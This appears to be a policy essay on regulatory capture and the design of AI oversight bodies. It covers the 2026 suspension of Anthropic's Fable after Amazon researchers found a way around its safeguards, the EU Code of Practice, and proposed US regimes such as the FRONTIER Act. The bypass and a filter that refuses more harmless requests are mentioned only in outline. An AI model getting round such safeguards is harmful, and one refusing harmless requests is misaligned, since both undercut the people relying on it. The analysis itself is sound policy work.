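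This began when Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and the government learned of their report. Anthropic and the government disagree about almost everything that followed. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the problem seriously and that Dario Amodei had been unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the government called without giving any details, asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, and had executives on the phone within 15 minutes.

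Anthropic and the administration also disagree about the danger. Administration officials believed the workaround opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic tested the technique and found that several weaker AI models could identify the same software flaws. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing products over flaws this small would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its account is detailed enough for others to check, while the government's letter did not explain the concern.

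Commerce let a small group of American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in between, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable AI models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Lutnick's letter also mentions an agreement to report malicious activity.

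Some of these commitments resemble what a safety regulator would ask for, and they may make the public safer. But it is unclear whether the law allowed the order. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that letting someone use an AI model counts as an export. The two sides settled, so no court had to decide. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

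### Why an agency would turn on a leading firm

Neither main account predicts that Commerce would shut down Fable. In a closed network, the agency depends on the biggest companies, so it should hesitate to take away a leading company's main product. In the competing-groups model, the agency might do so, but only after organized opponents had pushed for it, and no union or safety group is known to have asked for the shutdown.

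Supporters of the closed-network account could argue that the government punished Anthropic as an outsider, since it had quarreled with David Sacks and backed rules that most of the industry disliked. But the government also asked OpenAI, whose president had helped fund the campaign for light regulation, to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Sam Altman complained about "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

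A pluralist could point to Amazon, which sells its own AI models and might gain if Fable disappeared. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's biggest investors and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so it also had much to lose. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security. Its report influenced the decision in the sense that the order would probably not have come without it, but that doesn't mean Amazon wanted the order.

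Officials may simply have believed that Fable was dangerous. Theories of influence tend to leave this out because they treat an agency's decision as the result of pressure. The administration had signed its order on AI security ten days earlier, and several sources told Fox Business that the administration saw this release as the first test. An official who expected Anthropic to set an example on safety might well have lost patience when the company argued. This explanation fits the June order better than the Pentagon's designation, which punished Anthropic for insisting on more restrictions.

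The presidential account, with its sudden reversals and separate deals, fits both episodes best. It also fits Anthropic's June 30 post, in which the company asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic had supported regulation before, so the experience probably only strengthened that position.

Courts and outside groups limited the president's power somewhat. After the government acted against it in several places, Anthropic turned to the courts, as pluralists expect losers to do, and won in one of them. Outsiders filed 15 briefs in the Washington case, according to Anthropic's petition, and a think tank allied with Trump filed one supporting the Pentagon (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). But litigation is slow. Lin ruled six months after the Pentagon's letters, whereas the June order took effect within hours.

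Coercion may also bring a company closer to its regulator. Anthropic left the June talks with staff assigned to work beside government testers and a role in drafting standards for judging flaws like the one Amazon found. It is drafting them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If the government adopts those standards, a few large companies will have written a test that every later developer must pass. The closed-network model may then fit the next five years better than it fits June 2026.

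### Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, used a much more formal process. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places broadly described duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A Code of Practice sets out in detail how a developer can meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

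The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was, on paper, one of the most open processes any government has used for AI. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations joined in September 2024, including developers, academics, copyright owners and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment before the European Commission released the final Code on July 10, 2025.

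Access was less equal than it appears from the numbers. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up the Code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that developers had attended separate workshops with the experts in charge. Most civil society participants were limited to large online meetings, where they could submit short questions and vote for other people's.

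The Commission's defense is that everyone could comment in writing on every draft, and that independent experts, not companies, decided what to include. It also needed developers to say which measures were technically possible. This is partly reasonable, since a drafter who wants to know how long a safety test takes has to ask someone who runs them. But private workshops also let a company explain why a measure is impractical with no critic present to disagree, and readers of the written comments can't tell how much that explanation persuaded the drafters.

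Birhane and colleagues cite Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He was a French minister for digital affairs and later became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, France's leading AI developer. His move shows that Mistral could get good advice on dealing with governments, but not that the AI Office gave the company anything.

### What changed between the drafts

Birhane and colleagues also repeat the critics' main charge, that the drafters diluted the Code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts partly support this. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the serious risks that developers of the most capable AI models would have to assess. The third, in March 2025, required them to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.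 It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

The final Code is a little stronger than "optional" implies. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but also requires developers to consider a list of other harms, including harm to fundamental rights, and decide for themselves which ones their AI model could cause on a large scale. Developers must publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to reduce a serious risk. The AI Office sees the full reports, so outsiders will depend on it to notice a weak assessment.

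Describing the Code as diluted also leaves out who lost. The Code kept loss of control, a risk that many people in the industry considered speculative and that a Code written to suit the companies would hardly have included. It also requires outside evaluators to test the most capable AI models, with some exceptions, whereas California's SB 53 requires no audits. AI safety researchers did fairly well, but civil rights groups did badly, and organizations of writers, publishers and musicians complained that the drafters had largely ignored their comments on copyright. Critics of the industry were therefore competing with one another, as well as with the companies, for space in the Code, and those with the most technical arguments seem to have fared best.

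The companies split over the result. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed, though Google warned that the AI Act could slow development in Europe. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusal by one of the industry's largest companies would be odd if the industry had captured the process. Meta may have been in a different position from the rest because it was publishing downloadable AI models, whose use it can't monitor.

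The competing-groups model explains the Code best, although the groups had unequal access. The 2025 drafts changed under pressure from several directions, including from the US government, which wrote to the Commission that April to criticize the Code. This gave American developers a more powerful ally than any European charity had.

### Enforcement and "simplification"

The duties on general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the limit would be $3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office promised that during the first year it would work with signatories that had not yet put every measure in place instead of treating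 them as lawbreakers. For AI models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The office has had its full powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show whether it will use them against a large company.

The industry has had more success with the rest of the Act. Its strictest rules for companies that use AI in hiring, lending, education and similar decisions were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later the Commission proposed a "simplification" package that would delay these rules until as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Negotiators for the European Parliament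 and the member governments provisionally agreed to those dates in May 2026.

Birhane and colleagues describe this as the Commission uncritically adopting the industry's demands before the Act was fully in force. The sequence of events supports their description, since the Commission first refused the companies' requests and then gave them most of what they wanted.

The Commission explained that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were running late. They were, and a business can't easily follow a rule before anyone has finished writing the test for it. The Commission also argued that lower administrative costs would help small European firms. It proposed giving the AI Office more authority over products that a developer builds on its own AI models, which it would not have done if it only wanted to please developers.

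Both explanations could be true, because companies supply many of the people who write the standards. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found outsized industry influence over that work. Nobody has shown that companies slowed the standards down on purpose, but the delay postponed their costs whatever caused it.

The contrast between the Code and the delay fits the conditional model reasonably well. Developers disagreed about the Code, whose most demanding chapter affected only a few of them, and critics followed every draft. The delay, as in Colorado, helped many businesses, while most of the people it left unprotected don't know that they are unprotected. Wilson would call that client politics. Culpepper's version fits less well, because the campaign for a pause was not at all quiet. European leaders openly worried about falling behind the United States and China, and companies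 that wanted a delay could argue for it in public and expect to be heard.

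## How the design of the oversight body changes who can influence it

The companies that split over the EU's Code of Practice also want different things from an American oversight body. Washington is considering five main designs. One of them, the White House accord of September 2026, already operates as a voluntary agreement. Two others are bills that will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can rewrite them first.

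| | White House accord | Self-regulatory organization | FRONTIER Act | Department of AI | Charter authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | Each company pays its own auditor | Mostly the industry | Each developer pays its own verifier | Presumably taxpayers | Companies, through charter fees |
| **Who appoints?** | The company picks its auditor | Not settled, but most board members would be independent | The commerce secretary names the official in charge, and the developer picks a licensed verifier | The president, with the Senate's consent | Not settled |
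| **Who sets the standard?** | The companies | The organization, at first in consultation with developers | Congress in outline, Commerce and the verifiers in detail | The department | Congress and the authority |
| **Who tests?** | The company, and then its auditor | The organization, with federal laboratories | The verifier | The department | Government facilities and certified nonprofits |
| **Who can say no?** | Nobody outside the company | Nobody at first, later the organization | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The department | Congress or the authority |

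### An auditor that the company chooses

The accord is a one-page document that Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review, each company promised to put controls on its AI models, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of independent directors follow up on the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it.

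The company decides almost everything about the audit. The accord sets no auditor qualifications or test methods, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House added in December, none of which applies to the audit itself. Each company has until January 31 to set minimum internal standards for its safety controls, a month after it is due to hire its auditor. The auditor may therefore arrive before there are any standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards.

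American public companies also pay their own financial auditors. But since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, a separate board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has inspected those auditors and can fine them, while the accord has no equivalent board.

Zuckerberg had reportedly told Trump that a national regulator was a mistake, but Meta could still sign the accord because it doesn't create one. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, with questions still to answer. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. By then the companies will be used to the arrangement and can ask Congress to copy it.

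### An organization that the industry pays for

A self-regulatory organization makes and enforces rules for the industry that runs or funds it, while a public agency supervises. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Brokers that deal with the public have to join. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

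In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar oversight body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would pay most of the cost. Any organization whose AI model exceeded certain scores on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier lab and share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary until the tests were shown to work. After that, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. Developers would help design the first tests, but the oversight body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority.

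Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the new organization under the SEC. Two months later Trump signed the accord, which places much lighter demands on the companies.

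Anthropic's Jack Clark joined the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft in praising the proposal, but Axios reports that Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block releases from the start. Altman prefers an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research group, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the proposal self-serving.

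David Sacks thought the organization Hassabis proposed had merit and was better than direct government regulation. That is a little surprising, because Hassabis would let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough, and when Amodei asked in September for permission to coordinate, Sacks called it a cartel.

#### How well FINRA works

Critics have accused FINRA of leniency for years. Kahn cites a study by the consulting firm SLCG of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, but SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it isn't neutral. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, also said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

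Better evidence comes from the arbitration system that FINRA runs for disputes between brokers and their customers. Each side receives the same random list of arbitrators and can strike names from it. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that industry-friendly arbitrators were about 40% more likely to end up on a case than consumer-friendly ones. Even a neutral procedure like this can favor the industry, because brokers have been through it many times and know whom to strike, while most customers are doing it for the first time.

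Self-regulation has also had a notable success. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with improving safety. Another accident anywhere could have shut down everyone's reactors, so each utility had reason to want the others inspected. The institute could also rely on a government regulator to act if a plant ignored it.

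AI developers have some of the same shared interest, since one disaster could bring harsh rules for them all. But they compete directly and could gain a great deal by releasing first, whereas a utility didn't lose customers to a safer utility in another state. An organization of AI developers would also have far fewer members than FINRA. If five developers each supplied a fifth of its budget, losing any one of them would hurt it badly, while losing almost any single broker would barely affect FINRA's budget.

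The board may not solve this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. It adds that FINRA's examinations don't produce national security secrets, whereas tests of frontier AI models will. That secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find an equivalent of SLCG's 13 firms.

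### Licensed verifiers under Commerce

*To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (2024), a U.S. Senate bill from Mitt Romney and four other senators, would have created that office inside the Commerce Department. A later Senate bill would instead have had the Energy Department run standardized and sometimes classified tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

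In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have established CAISI permanently in law and given it $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The bill they introduced in July relies on private assessors instead. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

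The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary. This official would license independent verification organizations, which are private assessors that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. Smaller developers would have lighter duties, including a yearly audit for those that spent at least $1 billion.

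Some of the bill's details would give companies an opening to influence regulation. The under secretary would have 180 days from the bill's passage to write rules on safety plans, verifiers, and which changes to an AI model count as substantial. A new office with few staff would be tempted to start from whatever text the companies sent in. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds above which regulation applies but not lower them, so developers could lobby for an exemption, while critics who wanted wider coverage would have to go to Congress.

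The bill also gives verifiers a good reason to be strict and to report the problems they find. A verifier would lose its license if AI models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. However, losing the license is the main threat, because the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

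The developer would still choose its verifier, and nothing in the bill's section on verification stops it from switching to a more lenient one later. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, expects competition among them to improve their methods. That could happen if Commerce revoked bad verifiers' licenses. Otherwise, verifiers might compete on leniency, especially when each has only a few possible customers. The pseudonymous commentator amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, worries instead that too few verifiers would qualify and that new developers would run out of money while they waited.

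OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also asks Congress to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only a handful of companies and spares start-ups. House Democrat Josh Gottheimer takes a stricter position than one might expect from a candidate whom Leading the Future endorsed. He thinks private audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced AI models itself.

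Since the midterms, Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would require more reporting of safety incidents, add audits of AI that helps build its own successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A developer that got what it wanted from the Commerce Department could then still face a stricter rule in California.

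#### What happened when Boeing checked its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its inspections, because it can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every airplane. It once appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who answered to the agency for that work. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the people who acted on the FAA's behalf.

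Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor.

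Eight months earlier, a panel appointed by the Transportation Department had reached a different conclusion. It judged the delegation system sound and doubted that the airplane would have been safer if the FAA had done more of the work itself. The panel may be right that FAA staff would have missed the same fault, but that doesn't excuse a system that gave people who knew about it reason to keep quiet. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new representative and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the representatives' work.

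FRONTIER verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's engineers were, because they would work for separate companies and report directly to Commerce. But their job would be harder. The FAA had detailed standards and decades of accident records, while a verifier would have to propose its own methods for judging a technology that changes every few months. Commerce could also stop an AI model only if catastrophe were imminent, whereas the FAA could refuse to certify an airplane on ordinary safety grounds.

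### A separate department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would give the government much more power. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would need approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before deploying advanced systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

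According to The Standard, the ordinary rules would apply to AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers would have to stop training and modifying such models until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that people who recklessly broke some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty".

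Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Sanders as saying lawmakers could not "let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". Several employees of leading developers endorsed the bill, though their employers have asked for far weaker measures. The endorsers include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself.

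The pause would change what companies wanted from the department. Most regulated firms can operate under an understaffed regulator, but AI companies would lose money every day until the department had hired enough people. They would have good reason to lobby for its budget and to offer it their own staff. The department's first employees might include many people who had recently worked for the companies, because nobody else could start quickly. Opponents of AI could prolong the pause by delaying appointments in the Senate.

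A separate department would at least avoid the Commerce Department's conflict of interest, since Commerce promotes American AI abroad and would also judge its safety under the FRONTIER Act. Congress tried to end the same conflict in nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The split did not change attitudes quickly. In 1979, President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator. That isn't surprising, since the new agency had inherited the old one's regulatory staff. But keeping promotion and regulation together can be worse. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that the regulators had colluded with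 the industry.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on speed. A reactor takes years to build and then runs for decades, so a slow regulator can still review it before it starts. If an AI department took a year to judge a model, the developer would have replaced the model by the time the review ended. If models also needed approval before release, the review would keep useful products from the public for that year.

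### A charter from Congress

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed making AI companies' permission to operate depend on more than safety. Her National AI Charter Act, so far only an outline, would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones.

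Under the plan, charter companies would put a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a safety specialist on their boards. Government facilities would test high-risk systems before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and compared it with the terms banks and drug makers already have to meet.

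Separating infrastructure from AI systems would reduce the companies' political power as well as supervise how they use it, which none of the other designs attempts. Callander recommended keeping money, workers and public sympathy in separate companies for this reason. A cloud provider that could no longer own AI systems might even lobby against the developers it had once owned.

The vote in Congress is a much worse idea. American states once granted bank charters one at a time, by special act, and applicants bribed legislators or relied on political friends. From the late 1830s, many states instead passed general laws that let any bank open if it met the conditions. Jayapal's plan would bring back individual votes on charters for the largest companies. A developer could lobby against a rival's charter, much as established airlines could oppose new ones before the Civil Aeronautics Board.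 Each company would have to court legislators as its renewal approached. The plan would also give unions and other critics a real chance to block a powerful company, which is presumably part of its appeal.

#### What fees bought at the FDA

Charter fees would fund Jayapal's authority. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992, and the fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its drug program. The fees buy faster reviews but don't directly buy approval, because a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. In return, the agency promises to meet review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

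The fees sped up approvals, as intended. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The effect on safety is less clear. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than those approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. In the same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

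If both studies are right, the fees did more good than harm, but the deadlines made some decisions worse. AI developers would care at least as much about deadlines as drug companies do. They might gladly pay a large fee if the regulator promised to finish every review within 30 days.

The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it doesn't depend on any one of them, while an AI authority might get most of its income from a few developers. The FDA also gets evidence it knows how to judge, because companies have to run clinical trials before they apply for approval, and there is no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial for AI.

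### Deciding whether safeguards are adequate

The difference between the accord and the FRONTIER Act is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose a large developer has built an AI model that is good enough at biology to help researchers find drugs, but also to help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter that blocks 97% of attempts to get help making such a virus, and has to decide whether this is good enough.

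Under the accord, the company has the most influence over the outcome when it sets the target for its filter. The internal team checks the filter first, and then the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate as intended. If the company had set itself a target of 95%, the filter beats the target, and the auditor can honestly report that it works. The auditor may also think that 95% was far too low and tell the board committee, which can then order a better filter, release the model anyway or ask management for another opinion. The government and the public might never learn that the question came up.

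A FRONTIER verifier would have to judge the target as well as the filter. The bill considers safeguards adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In simplified form, the safeguards pass if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the damage it would do. Suppose the benefit is $30 billion and the catastrophe would do $2 trillion in damage. The safeguards pass if the chance of catastrophe is below 1.5%. If the developer persuades the verifier that the benefit is really $60 billion, the acceptable chance doubles to 3%, and the filter hasn't improved at all. The bill doesn't require verifiers to put everything in dollars, but they would have to make some comparison of this kind, and the developer would know more than anyone about the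 benefits.

Suppose the verifier decides the filter is inadequate. It sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a version with sensitive parts removed.

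If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding by the secretary. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

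The bill sets no fine for leaving the filter as it is if the danger is serious but not imminent. It does fine developers for failing to file reports or cooperate with verifiers, and Commerce could write rules on when repairs become compulsory. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to close such gaps earlier. Under the current text, a developer's lawyers would do best to concede that the filter could be better and argue that the danger is not imminent.

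The final decision would belong to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire, so a developer on good terms with the White House might escape an order that the verifier thought necessary. The bill would also give developers some protection from the president, because federal officials could restrict a frontier AI model over an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill, and they would have to give written reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut off Fable after a letter that didn't explain the government's concern.

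### Safeguards and their costs

Any of these designs could add protection against capture, most obviously by keeping funding out of the companies' control so that they can't punish a strict regulator by paying less. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but Congress decides how much it can spend. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use only non-industry money to write safety standards, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. The drawback is that the regulator then depends on Congress, which can also underfund it. CAISI takes no fees from developers, and its small budget pays for little expertise.

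Preventing companies from choosing their own verifiers has the best evidence behind it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 of these plants. Half kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they checked reduced their pollution.

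The researchers changed several things at once, so random assignment may account for only part of the improvement. It would also be harder to use for AI. Any trained technician can measure smoke, but a verifier may need months to understand a developer's systems, and much of that knowledge would be lost each time a new verifier took over. A lottery would also make little difference if Commerce had licensed only three verifiers. In a simpler version, the developer would pay, but Commerce would assign the verifier for a fixed term of several years.

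Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they join a company they regulated, are meant to stop companies from rewarding leniency with jobs. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of this risk among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 SEC lawyers, they found that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, probably because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. A wait of a year or two for officials who had made decisions about a particular developer would therefore deter fewer good recruits from joining an AI agency than a long ban on working anywhere in the industry.

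Publishing a list of officials' meetings costs very little. The White House office that reviews regulations already does this, which is how Haeder and Yackee could show who lobbied it. A published list helps most against quiet influence, because critics can ask for a meeting once they know a company has had one. The list wouldn't reveal what anyone said, and some discussions of security flaws would have to stay secret. Companies could also take their requests to people who don't publish their meetings. For example, a rule for Commerce officials wouldn't have covered Zuckerberg's reported call to Trump.

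Paid public advocates address Olson's problem by giving unorganized people a lawyer and some experts. Most American states have an office that represents household customers when electric companies ask to raise their prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied these cases from 1980 to 2007 and found that regulators allowed utilities lower profits where such an office existed. A similar advocate in AI regulation could read the long technical submissions that exhaust smaller groups and challenge a developer's estimate of its own benefits. But it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the regulator, and each challenge would take time. It would also have to decide which public interests to argue for, because electricity customers mostly want lower bills, whereas the public's interest in AI includes cheap products, safe products and secure jobs.

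In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes capture easier. They proposed bringing in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator saw, sit in on negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. Because the company might win over the group too, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

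Jayapal's plan for union and public-interest directors resembles this, but it puts the outsiders inside the company, where directors normally owe their loyalty to the company. Ayres and Braithwaite would include them in the regulator's discussions. In the virus example, a safety group would learn that the filter let through 3% of attempts, could object before the verifier and the developer agreed on a repair, and could sue if Commerce did nothing about a serious gap. But the group would also need to know how people got past the filter, and a leak of that information could cause the disaster the group wanted to prevent. Commerce would therefore have to limit the role to people with security clearances, and many of the experts who qualified would have worked for a developer or the government.
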